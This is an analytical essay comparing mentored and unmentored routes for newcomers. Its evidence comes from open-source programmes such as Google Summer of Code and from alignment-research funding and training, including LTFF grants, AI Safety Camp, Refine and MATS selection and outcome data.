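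The mentored newcomers had other advantages, though. Google Summer of Code applicants must write a proposal, and projects accept only some of them. *Empirical Analysis of Pull Requests for Google Summer of Code* (2024) also describes the stipend that Google pays to participants who meet set milestones. Hacktoberfest, by contrast, is open to anyone. Ouf and Guizani also give no separate core rate for the solo newcomers they matched with mentored ones. If the mentoring programmes worked with projects where it is easier to reach the core, 9.6% is the wrong figure to compare with 14.0%.

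### The trouble with matching on commits

For each event participant, Ouf and Guizani looked for a solo newcomer to the same project who had made between half and one and a half times as many commits. Everyone in the study had made at least three commits. Ouf and Guizani mention no cut-off date for the count, so it apparently includes commits made during and after the event. This is a problem because a mentor may well increase the number of commits.

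Suppose a newcomer would make 10 commits alone and makes 20 with a mentor's help. The matching rule pairs this person with someone who made 10 to 30 commits alone and is probably more skilled or more determined. If the two then do equally well, the study finds no benefit, even though the mentor doubled the newcomer's output.

The rule also comes close to matching people on the outcome. Core status depends on commits, so two people who join a project at the same time and make the same number will usually both reach the core or both miss it. A gap can still appear because the match is loose or because of timing. Forty commits in six months might put someone among a young project's main contributors, but the same number over four years might never do so, because other people's totals keep growing. Event participants who reached the core took a median of 7.5 months, compared with 9.0 for solo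 newcomers, so part of their higher rate may come from doing the same amount of work sooner. This makes it hard to tell whether the true effect of mentoring is larger or smaller than 4.4 points.

A better comparison would match people on what they did before joining, such as their commits to other projects. Comparing accepted and narrowly rejected applicants to Google Summer of Code would be better still, since GitHub would show the later contributions of both.

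### Months of activity

The figures for how long people stayed are less reliable than the core rates because they cover different groups. Ouf and Guizani acknowledge that the 9.8 months for events without mentors covers only the minority who continued after the event, while the 5.9 months for events with mentors covers every mentored participant. This difference may fully explain why stays appear longer without mentors, which they call a "mentorship paradox".

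The 8.2-month median for all events seems to have the same fault. The median of two groups combined always lies between their separate medians. If most people at the unmentored events left when the event ended, the median for everyone at those events was two months or less, and the combined median could not have been higher than the 5.9 months for mentored events. The 8.2 months must therefore leave out many early dropouts. Comparing it with the 4.8 months for solo newcomers is fair only if Ouf and Guizani left out early dropouts from that group too, and they don't mention doing so.

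That leaves 5.9 months for mentored newcomers and 4.8 for solo ones. The programme itself accounts for about three of the 5.9 months, so the typical participant left roughly three months after it ended.

Even this small lead is doubtful, because two of the study's rules may shorten the solo newcomers' time. Ouf and Guizani excluded from the solo group anyone who was active during event periods. If they applied this to every year's events, they removed people who contributed steadily for a whole year, since those people would almost certainly have been active in the summer. The five-month rule also undercounts the time of occasional contributors, because someone who fixes a bug in January and comes back in September counts as having left in January. Solo newcomers had the longest span from first to last contribution of the three groups, which suggests that many did come back.

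Ouf and Guizani also sorted 3,509 of the newcomers by how their activity varied over their first 12 weeks:

| Activity in the first 12 weeks | Newcomers | Became core contributors | Median months before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1,074 | 23.7% | 13 |
| On and off | 1,251 | 24.5% | 14 |
| Early burst that faded | 1,184 | 21.4% | 8 |

These figures can't describe the same people as the earlier ones. The core rates by activity pattern imply about 814 core contributors among 3,509 newcomers, but the rates by group imply only about 434 among all 4,002. The medians also look too high. About 69% of mentored newcomers were steady, and steady newcomers had a reported median stay of 13 months, yet the median for all mentored newcomers was 5.9 months. Perhaps Ouf and Guizani calculated the results by activity pattern only for people who had already stayed for some time. That would raise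 both the core rates and the medians, but they don't mention doing this.

*Same Project Different Start* (2026) gives conflicting figures for newcomers' patterns of activity. In the abstract on the conference's website, 77.6% of solo newcomers have an early burst that fades. In the full paper, 24.0% do, and most of the rest contribute on and off. Ouf and Guizani advise projects to use the first 12 weeks as an early warning of who will leave. That advice may be sensible, but their figures are too inconsistent to support it.

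### After the mentoring ends

Ouf and Guizani think mentored newcomers come to depend on their mentors and gradually leave without them. The data can't separate this explanation from others, because Google Summer of Code participants lose their stipend and deadlines at the same time as their mentor, and many have to return to their studies.

The drop-off in contributions after Summer of Code is well documented. Silva (2019), in *Engagement in Open Source Software Projects via Summer of Code Programs*, traced the commits of 367 students who took part between 2013 and 2015. Of the 307 who were new to their project, about 45% made no commits after the programme, and about 16% were still contributing more than a year later. This last group made commits on a median of only 14 separate days after the programme. Among the 60 students with prior experience of the project, about 23% continued for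 more than a year.

Students' own accounts are more positive. *Google Summer of Code* (Silva, Wiese and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 141 students from the 2010 to 2015 rounds. About 57% recalled intending to keep contributing, and 83% said they had done so at least rarely. Only 14% of the students contacted replied, and those who had stayed involved were probably more likely to answer. The survey also suggests that money explains some of the drop-off, since about 30% of students considered the stipend essential to taking part.

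Ouf and Guizani recommend, but have not tested, a "graduation phase" in which mentees take on continuing duties and join a group of peers before they lose their mentor. This should help if dependence on mentors causes the drop-off, but it would do much less for students who leave because they need paid work.

Low retention matters more when mentoring takes a lot of time. One mentor told Silva and colleagues that taking part had taken about 200 hours. The Debian project stayed out of the 2017 programme because some of its regular mentors were worn out. If 200 hours per student is typical, and if the whole 4.4-point gap in core rates is due to mentoring, mentors spend about 4,500 hours for each additional core contributor. Both assumptions are rough, and projects also benefit from the code students write during the summer. Silva found that about 59% of the students had code accepted into their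 project's main version in that period.

### Why earlier studies disagree

Labuschagne and Holmes (2015), in *Do Onboarding Programs Work?*, studied programmes at Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, that gave newcomers mentors and picked out easy bugs for them. Developers who joined through these programmes were half as likely to become long-term members as those who joined without them. Ouf and Guizani contrast this with a survey by Silva and colleagues, in which about 53% of students reported contributing more often after Google Summer of Code than before.

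Both findings can be true, because Labuschagne and Holmes compared participants with other newcomers, while Silva and colleagues compared students with their own earlier activity. About a third of those students had never contributed to anyone else's open-source project, so any later contribution counted as an increase. A student who goes from nothing to two small fixes a year has improved, but may still do far less than someone who joined unaided. Silva and colleagues concluded that most projects did not gain long-term contributors from the programme.

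The contrast between Mozilla's poor result and the higher core rate for mentored newcomers in Ouf and Guizani's data is harder to explain. The programmes may have attracted different people. Experienced programmers who want to fix a particular fault in Firefox don't need a list of easy bugs, so the people who need one may be less skilled or only curious, and would be less likely to stay with or without a mentor. Google Summer of Code favours more skilled and motivated students because they compete for places. Silva found that some applicants had begun committing code before they knew whether they would get in.

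The mentoring also differs in length. Mozilla's *How To Contribute Code To Firefox* directs newcomers to bugs that come with a mentor, who helps them fix the bug and submit the fix. Mozilla also lists harder bugs, each with a mentor, for people who have finished an easy one. If the programmes worked this way when Labuschagne and Holmes studied them, a newcomer's mentoring could end after a single bug. Three months with the same mentor gives a newcomer much more time to learn how a project works.

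More intensive support does seem to produce more activity while it lasts. In 2013 Facebook and Stanford University ran a programme that placed about 120 students from more than a dozen universities in nine open-source projects. The students met their mentors at a three-day event in California and then worked in small teams, with the mentors helping online. Fagerholm, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Onboarding in Open Source Software Projects*, compared 20 of the students with 20 other developers in the same projects, over each person's first 12 weeks:

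| Total over 12 weeks | 20 mentored students | 20 other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 64 | 19 |
| Proposed changes | 111 | 37 |
| Messages | 251 | 92 |

For the unmentored developers, the 12 weeks began just before their first recorded activity, so this group excluded anyone who tried to contribute and failed. The mentored group could include such people, which makes its lead more impressive. But the mentored students took part through their universities and had teammates, so mentoring may explain only part of the threefold difference. Their 12 weeks also fell entirely within the programme, and Fagerholm and colleagues left open whether the lead would last.

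Their fuller study of the programme, *The Role of Mentoring and Project Characteristics for Onboarding* (2014), also found that mentored developers became active earlier than others. The benefit was greater in more mature projects. A funder might therefore get less from placing newcomers with a group that is also new.

### Easy first tasks

Mozilla's programmes relied on easy first bugs, which may help newcomers start contributing without preparing them to stay. Most advice on helping newcomers is based on opinion. For example, in *The Multifaceted Nature of Mentoring in OSS*, Feng, Steinmacher and colleagues (2025) asked 70 mentors about the problems newcomers face and matched 17 of these problems with 21 strategies, but did not measure whether the strategies work.

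Turzo, Sultana and Bosu (2024), in *From First Patch to Long-Term Contributor*, tested such advice. They collected 15 recommendations from 16 earlier studies, ten of which relied on interviews or surveys, and examined whether following each one made a project more likely to accept a newcomer's change. Their data came from five large projects, including Android and LibreOffice, and from 1,155 GitHub projects, which they divided into three groups by level of activity. This gave eight sets of results.

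The recommendations to fix a bug and to keep the number of added lines small held up in seven of the eight sets of results. In the busiest GitHub projects, changes for tasks labelled as suitable for beginners had 5.6 times the odds of acceptance of other changes. In moderately busy projects they had twice the odds, and in the quietest there was no clear difference. Writing longer or more readable titles and descriptions mostly made no difference or was associated with slightly lower odds of acceptance. Replying quickly to reviewers helped in four sets of results and hurt in two.

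Newcomers on GitHub had better odds of acceptance with simple changes, while people who had already had a change accepted did better with complex ones. In the busier projects, newcomers had four to five times the odds of acceptance with documentation changes than with other changes, but others gained no advantage from them. Turzo and colleagues recommend moving on to harder tasks after a few successes.

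This would fit the Mozilla result if participants there kept to easy bugs and never learned enough to become useful members. But Turzo and colleagues measured whether projects accepted each change, and did not track which newcomers stayed. People who attempt complex changes are also likely to be more skilled, so a beginner who copied them might not succeed as often.

A mentor can help by judging when a newcomer is ready for a harder task. In open source, the mentor can usually choose that task from a long list of known bugs. Few research groups keep a similar list of small, well-defined problems, so preparing first tasks for a junior researcher probably takes more of a mentor's time.

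## Alignment research on individual grants and in lightly supervised programmes

Anyone can start doing alignment research, as with open-source software, but for years beginners had few people to learn from. In 2021, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which funded many individual alignment researchers, could name only one academic laboratory with a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety. Many openings for junior researchers were informal, and some people got one by emailing a researcher they had never met.

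Money was easier to find. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), the independent researcher John Wentworth wrote that an LTFF application took a few hours at most and usually got a decision in under a month. He also wrote that the fund complained of having too few good projects to fund. A funder in that position will probably pay people to work alone. Some researchers also thought that working alone suited the subject.

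### The argument for working alone

Alignment researchers disagree about methods and even about how to describe the problem. Wentworth compares them to the people who studied light before Newton, each of whom had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. He is fairly sure existing approaches won't be enough. The field therefore needs people who have new ideas about which problems matter most and aren't committed to the strategies of senior researchers.

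Wentworth's guide is for people who already have the technical skills, which he thinks usually means graduate-level knowledge. He had worked as a data scientist, and his undergraduate courses resembled a doctoral programme. He left his job in late 2018, got his first grant a year later and was earning about $90,000 a year when he wrote the guide. He tells newcomers to publish their ideas on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment research appears, and to ask established researchers directly for comments.

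Adam Shimi, who worked at the alignment company Conjecture, argued in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that newcomers who train under an established researcher absorb that person's view of the problem and then struggle to explore a very different one. He described MATS as an accelerated PhD that supplies researchers for existing lines of work. But he also thought that people who start alone get almost no feedback, which makes it hard to stay motivated or keep their work relevant.

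Both arguments support giving newcomers independence much more strongly than they support leaving them unsupervised. A mentor who reads every draft but lets the newcomer choose the question would give Wentworth most of what he wants. Evidence from other sciences supports the same conclusion, since the protégés who did well on their own topics had all trained under someone first.

Working without a mentor doesn't guarantee originality either. Wentworth quotes Shimi's remark that most people who look for a direction nobody has tried end up choosing the most obvious one. Wentworth recommends using knowledge that others in the field lack, and he has drawn on systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. A newcomer with the usual background in programming and machine learning is likely to repeat earlier work, and a mentor could point this out before they spend six months on it.

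### The argument against

Some grantmakers were wary of solo research. The LTFF manager who could name only one suitable laboratory also set a high bar for long independent projects, because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. In 2021 he nevertheless recommended $60,000 for a year of independent research by Shimi, who had a doctorate in computer science and wanted to join an organisation eventually. Shimi was also getting about an hour a week of informal mentoring from an established alignment researcher.

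In 2023 another manager advised an applicant to look for a job at an alignment organisation, where he thought people were generally more productive than on their own. The manager still recommended a $50,000 grant, because competition for those jobs was so strong that the applicant probably wouldn't be hired.

This was a reasonable decision even if the manager was right about organisations. A newcomer who can choose between a mentored place and solo research should probably take the mentored place. If an applicant has no mentored option, the funder has to compare solo research with what the applicant would otherwise do, such as an unrelated job. Much of the disagreement over independent research may come from people comparing it with different alternatives.

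### The grants of 2018 and 2019

Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), tried to find out what had become of the grants that LTFF made in November 2018 and April 2019. The recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and rated the other 23:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
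| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants that Sempere rated, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Yet he puts the success rate at "30 to 40%", without showing the calculation. He may have measured success by money, since those 11 grants received about 40% of it. Or he may have included the five grants he didn't rate, which would lower the share to 39% by number and 33% by money.

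The six grants with very little information make a bigger difference. The 48% figure counts them all as failures. Without them, the success rate is 11 out of 17, or 65%, and if all six had succeeded it would be 74%. Sempere relied on brief searches of Google and two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A missing result is therefore weak evidence of failure, especially for someone working outside an institution.

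None of these figures is a success rate for unsupervised research, because many of the grants were for other things. Sempere published his assessments of only two grants. One paid $39,000 for Robert Miles's videos about alignment, whose average view count had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. The other paid $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow. He kept the remaining assessments private to avoid embarrassing people, so outsiders can't separate the research grants from the rest. Some of the researchers also had their work checked. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, would assess the quality of one grantee's work.

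The ratings are also relative to expectations, so a modest project that did as well as expected could be rated higher than an ambitious one that fell short but produced something more valuable.

Sempere's most useful observation for a funder is that people with experience of the work they proposed seemed to do much better. He suggests that people might pursue a direction unpaid, show that they can do it, and then get funding. This would reduce the funder's risk but favour people who can afford to work unpaid. Experienced people would probably also do better with a mentor, so the observation helps a funder choose grantees but doesn't show how much supervision they need.

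### Later grants and the end of LTFF

LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each on average, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026). Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who managed the fund, listed its grants from May 2023 to March 2024. These grants ranged from $500 towards a laptop to $275,000 for an interpretability research platform, and many were stipends for a few months of research or study. Wentworth received $200,000 for another year of work.

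The type of grant on this list is a poor guide to the amount of supervision. More than a dozen of the grants paid people to continue projects they had begun at MATS. One recipient had a named supervisor for a six-month interpretability project, and another was joining a professor's research group in Melbourne. Even a complete record of what individual grantees achieved would provide little evidence about working alone unless it also included who had reviewed their work. This applies to the fund's successes too, which Zhang and colleagues say include research on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable concepts inside language models.

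Zhang and colleagues describe one case in which the managers directly compared ways of supporting a junior researcher. The fund gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards tuition for a master's degree at Stanford. The managers compared him with MATS graduates who were close to the funding threshold. They thought he was better than the median MATS graduate at finding research directions and motivating himself, though he might get less alignment mentoring than people extending a MATS project. They also considered a master's degree less risky for the student than independent research, because universities offer more social support and mental health safeguards.

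Mukobi went on to produce several publications and was accepted by four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to. This is one case, which the managers chose to highlight and described as unlikely to be typical, but their reasoning is informative. They preferred the degree partly because they expected it to be easier on the person, which studies of papers and citations leave out. They were also willing to accept less mentoring for someone who seemed to need less.

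Nobody appears to have published a systematic follow-up of LTFF's individual grants since Sempere's review. In 2023 the fund's managers said they were working on evaluations, particularly of grants that let people study full-time to enter the field. They later said they had commissioned some work but were unhappy with the results.

In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it would close. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that they had other work they considered more valuable, and that many of the grants they liked best, including some to individuals, were legally complex. Other funders had also begun making many grants for technical AI safety and career changes.

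The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, still accepts applications from individuals. But Lundin, who runs it, believes the field now has many ways to find and develop people and too few organisations for them to work in. If so, the shortage of alternatives that once justified paying newcomers to work alone has eased, although mentored places may still be very competitive.

Lundin expects most of the new fund's grants to yield little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. On this view, a success rate of 30% or 40% is neither good nor bad, as Sempere also recognised. But when great successes are so rare, a fund is very hard to evaluate. If one grant in 50 is a great success, a fund that makes 23 grants has a 63% chance of having none, so a review as small as Sempere's couldn't distinguish a good strategy from a useless one. Lundin has promised quarterly reports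 that include assessments of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp offers newcomers more company than a solo grant but less of a mentor's time than an individual placement. Participants work in project teams under a research lead for a few weeks or months, then write up their findings. According to AI Safety Camp, one edition had 130 participants in 26 projects, an average of five per project.

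The organisers of AI Safety Camp commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to estimate how many researchers the camp had added to the field. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin surveyed past participants for the resulting report, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), and 24 of them (about 10%) replied. Because enthusiasts and critics are the most likely to answer surveys, they also traced the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online.

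About two thirds of the 101 had written something about AI or AI safety, including forum posts, and nearly half had a publication. Most of them might have done so without the camp. Holton and Yagudin therefore looked for people who had first published on the subject after the camp, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it, and found 21. Eight of these (7.9% of the 101) had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields and had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

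In the survey, four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the share falls to 1.6% of all 249 participants. Holton and Yagudin settled on a range of 5% to 10%. For eight people out of 101, sampling error alone gives a wider range, from about 4% to 15%.

To estimate the cost of each new researcher, they assumed 100 participants a year and took the lowest and highest budgets that the organisers had proposed:

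| Annual budget | If 10% become researchers | If 5% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The assessment's summary gives only the middle two figures, $12,000 and $30,000. At the survey's most cautious rate of 1.6%, the cost would be roughly $37,000 to $190,000.

Holton and Yagudin compare the camp with LTFF's grants for full-time study, which averaged $53,000 a year. They argue that the camp would cost about the same or less per new researcher even if every grant produced one. But their estimate of the camp's cost leaves out participants' time. At a rate of 5% to 10%, the camp needs 10 to 20 participants for each new researcher. If each participant gave the equivalent of one month's full-time work, valued at $53,000 a year, that would add $44,000 to $88,000 per researcher. The time isn't wasted if the projects are useful, but including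 it makes the camp's advantage over a study grant much less clear.

The two kinds of support often reach the same people. In a comment on the assessment, one former participant said he had left his job, spent four months on his camp project and on learning the necessary skills, attended MATS, and then done about a year of independent research on outside funding. The camp, MATS and the funder could each count him as a success. Adding up their successes would exaggerate how many researchers they had produced in total, and dividing each programme's budget by its own successes understates its cost per researcher.

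The assessment's biggest weakness is the lack of a comparison group. People who apply to the camp are already interested in alignment, and some with no research experience would have entered the field another way. But excluding everyone with research experience also excludes anyone the camp persuaded to switch from another area of AI. The assessment didn't measure the quality of participants' research. It also discloses that Arb Research's directors were former participants and that the camp's organisers had commented on a draft.

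Comparing the camp with more selective programmes would be misleading. Another commenter recalled that the 2018 camp admitted about 80% of applicants, while MATS admitted about 3% in 2023. He thought the camp had helped him mainly through encouragement, which he called a "hero licence". If others benefit in the same way, a short, cheap programme could help some newcomers a great deal without much supervision. But people encouraged to try research may still need a mentor to become good at it.

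### Refine

Refine was Shimi's attempt to give newcomers feedback without handing them a mentor's research agenda. LTFF funded it, and Conjecture ran it from August to October 2022. It began with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how researchers can make progress in alignment. For the next ten weeks, participants repeatedly came up with an idea, discussed its assumptions and weaknesses with Shimi, and either developed it or wrote it up and moved on. Shimi called himself a generalist mentor, someone who could criticise almost any approach without promoting one.

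The five participants received a stipend, travel and housing. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a great deal about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it. The aim was to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own.

In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the result as zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

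The programme went quite well by ordinary standards. Participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and several researchers told Shimi that participants had come to understand the problem deeply. All five participants said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. But the mentoring trials showed that participants' praise is a poor guide to a programme's effects.

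Shimi mostly blames how applicants were selected. He had advertised on websites and chat groups linked to effective altruism and the LessWrong community, so his applicants had a lot in common, and he had no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. This weakens his original argument against mentors. If people who read the same forums arrive with similar assumptions, avoiding established mentors will not diversify their ideas much. Recruiting from other disciplines might do more, even if the recruits had ordinary mentors.

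Five participants are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if each had a 45% chance of developing a radically new agenda, all five would fail about one time in 20. Developing one in three months was also an extremely demanding target. Another alignment researcher who had discussed the programme with Shimi considered it more of a success than he did.

Shimi regularly reviewed everyone's work in Refine, although it is sometimes described as a programme without mentors. So it tested one kind of mentoring, and the result can't show how the same five people would have done alone or under specialists. Shimi decided against a second round. He thought MATS was doing a good job of training conceptual researchers, and he had come to doubt that creating new researchers with new agendas was the right goal. AFFINE, a later residential seminar, also concentrates on finding new ways to frame the alignment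 problem, and its participants do much of the teaching.

### Rejected applicants

Sempere, Arb Research and Shimi studied only accepted applicants, whereas Neufeld could compare the Emmy Noether Programme's winners with its rejected applicants. No public record of the Long-Term Future Fund's rejected applicants allows the same comparison. The closest substitute is a list of proposals that the fund narrowly rejected or accepted, but its managers fictionalised the entries to protect applicants' privacy.

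The fund's private records would be unusually informative because its managers gave applications numerical ratings, and the rating needed for a grant changed with the fund's finances. Zhang and colleagues report that this threshold rose at the end of 2022, peaked around September 2023 and then fell. The managers estimated that the first rise would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. Applicants with the same rating could therefore get a grant one year and be rejected the next, for reasons unrelated to their ability.

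Anyone with access to the ratings could compare what those two groups did afterwards, but would have to allow for other changes in the field between the two years and for people who found money elsewhere. The fund has closed, but its managers gave most of the applications that applicants had agreed to share to Lightcone Commons, a new platform for funders.

That comparison would show what a grant adds, but a funder choosing between solo grants and mentored places also needs to know what a mentor adds. Some applicants MATS rejected presumably went on to work alone on LTFF grants. If the two organisations matched their records, they could compare these people with the fellows MATS narrowly chose over them.

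## A mentored fellowship in alignment: MATS

Like the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees, MATS fellows get money to do research, but they also get a mentor and an office shared with people doing similar work. MATS has kept better records than most programmes of its kind, covering applications, mentors' ratings, and fellows' later papers and jobs. But it has not published what happened to the applicants it rejected.

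### What a fellow gets

MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a programme of 10 to 12 weeks with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus written messages in between. The time varies by stream, which is a group of fellows and mentors who share a research agenda. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. One stream in MATS's *Autumn 2026* offers a single weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes by default.

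Fellows also have a research manager, a MATS staff member who follows their progress, comments on their plans and helps when a project stalls. Most fellows meet their manager every week, so a fellow with a busy mentor still has to explain the project to someone regularly, though the manager may not be able to judge the idea. Most fellows share an office, meals and housing with the rest of their cohort.

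Fellows' control over their research questions also varies. In one cybersecurity stream, mentors assign the direction and fellows decide how to pursue it. In a stream run jointly by mentors from several organisations, dozens of researchers pitch projects, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try projects before stating their preferences.

For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. For summer 2027, it is offering a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing.

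After the main programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) reports that about 75% of fellows continue, and that the extension makes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. Mentors stay involved, but MATS expects fellows to work with a high degree of autonomy by then. Fellows move from close supervision towards independence, much as the most successful protégés in other sciences seem to have done.

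### Selection in 2026

*MATS fellow selection*, a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026, is the fullest account of how MATS chooses people. It names no author, but MATS (2026) almost certainly wrote it, because it draws on confidential applications and mentors' ratings and was meant to help plan the autumn 2026 round. It also uses the name Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, which MATS's chief executive, Ryan Kidd, lists as the organisation's name from 2026.

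One of the analyses, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, gives the numbers for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |
| Put on the waiting list | 63 | 2.9% |

A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and then graded the materials of the rest. About three quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, where the combined score was 50% research skills, 35% technical skills and 15% soft skills. The mentors then reviewed the applicants who passed and ranked the ones they wanted.

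The combined score was a rough guide to the mentors' choices. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, about two thirds of the time an applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher score than one whom no stream ranked, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*. None of the other tests MATS tried adding to the score clearly improved on it.

One mentor, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, ran a separate selection process. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of his 23 trainees had not passed the central second stage. This suggests that MATS rejects some people whom an experienced mentor would gladly train. The results for those 14 aren't available yet, so this doesn't show that the central process was wrong about them.

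### Papers, jobs and alumni surveys

Around the start of 2026, MATS reported that 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations, and that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security. By December 2026, it reported more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations, and said that 75% of pre-2026 alumni worked in the field. The two percentages cover different groups of alumni and may use different definitions, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that fellows are doing worse.

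These figures are impressive for a young field, but they describe the work of very carefully chosen people with experienced coauthors. The employment figure is also weaker because some mentors work at the organisations that later hire fellows, so a place at MATS can act as a long job interview, whether or not it makes anyone a better researcher.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or the closely related problem of controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were.

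The survey also found that 68% had published alignment research during or after MATS, most commonly as a post on LessWrong. When MATS asked how it had contributed, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a weak claim. Only 8% said MATS had made their publication much better.

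Of the alumni surveyed, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Alumni got less from mentors who had little time or little mentoring experience. The high rating for peers matters to a funder because an office can provide peers without using more of mentors' time. But all of these alumni had both mentors and peers, so the survey can't show how they would have managed with only one.

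A second survey in 2025 drew 123 replies. MATS's *Where do MATS alumni go?* counts what respondents credited for the programme's effect on them:

| What helped | Mentions |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS's staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill came first in the survey, although the written summary puts connections and the résumé ahead of it. The next three items all help a person get hired, perhaps partly at the expense of other applicants.

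### Fellows who stayed on

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts how many fellows in each cohort had published at least one paper. It lists cohorts such as 6.0 and 6.1 without explaining the difference, but the ".1" cohorts are almost certainly the fellows who took the extension. The analysis assigns each person to their latest cohort, and MATS described the extension as a separate cohort in its call for applications to 7.0. Of the 96 people listed under 8.0 or 8.1, 75 (78%) are under 8.1, which is close to the 75% of fellows who MATS says continue into the extension.

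On that reading, the results are:

| Intake | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension | Published, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | none yet | 12 of 87 (14%) |

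The lower publication rates for intakes 8 and 9 probably reflect having less time to publish more than lower quality. According to MATS, the fellows in 9.0 had had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for those in 6.0. Comparing the two groups within an intake mostly avoids this problem, because they started together. In all four intakes that can be compared, those who stayed on were more likely to publish, by 10 to 32 percentage points.

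More months of mentored research probably do produce more papers, but MATS chose who could stay. For cohort 7.0, acceptance into the extension depended largely on the mentor's endorsement and outside funding. For 8.0, MATS replaced the funding requirement with a blind review of the fellow's research plan. Mentors have good reason to endorse fellows whose projects are going well, and fellows with half-finished papers have good reason to stay. Either could produce a gap like the one for intake 6 (62% against 94%) even if the extension itself added little.

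The review of research plans is unlikely to have created the gap. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found almost no correlation between scores on these plans and later publication. For the 100 fellows in cohort 8.0, the correlation was −0.03. The mentor's endorsement and the fellow's own decision could still explain the gap, but MATS has published no data on either. Selection may also have worked in the other direction, since some strong fellows presumably left early for jobs where they publish little.

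Even a clean comparison would measure the combined effect of several things. Fellows on the extension get a mentor's continued advice, but they also get 6 to 12 more months of pay, computing and colleagues. Someone on a solo grant of the same length would also have more time to finish a paper.

### Predicting who does well

MATS has had limited success predicting from applications who will do well. This limits how well it can adjust for ability when comparing fellows with other people.

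For publications, the analysts fitted a separate model to each of four cohorts. The models gave a published fellow a higher forecast than an unpublished one 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the analysts tested each model on the same fellows they had used to fit it, which makes any model look more accurate, and they apparently left out everyone who took the extension. They fitted the model for cohort 8.0 to 21 people. In the two most recent cohorts, the most useful predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's earlier publications. This is consistent with Sempere's impression that experienced grantees did better.

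Mentors' ratings were harder to predict. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports in a table that the information in applications accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0, although the accompanying text puts all three below 25%. Even these figures overstate how well applications predict ratings. The models for the last two cohorts used roughly seven to nine pieces of information about 55 to 67 fellows. With so few fellows, the same number of random predictors would be expected to account for about 11% to 17% of the variation.

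The clearest result concerns a commercial coding test from CodeSignal. MATS had noticed in cohort 8.0 that the test predicted who got in but not how they performed. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found the same in the cohorts before and after:

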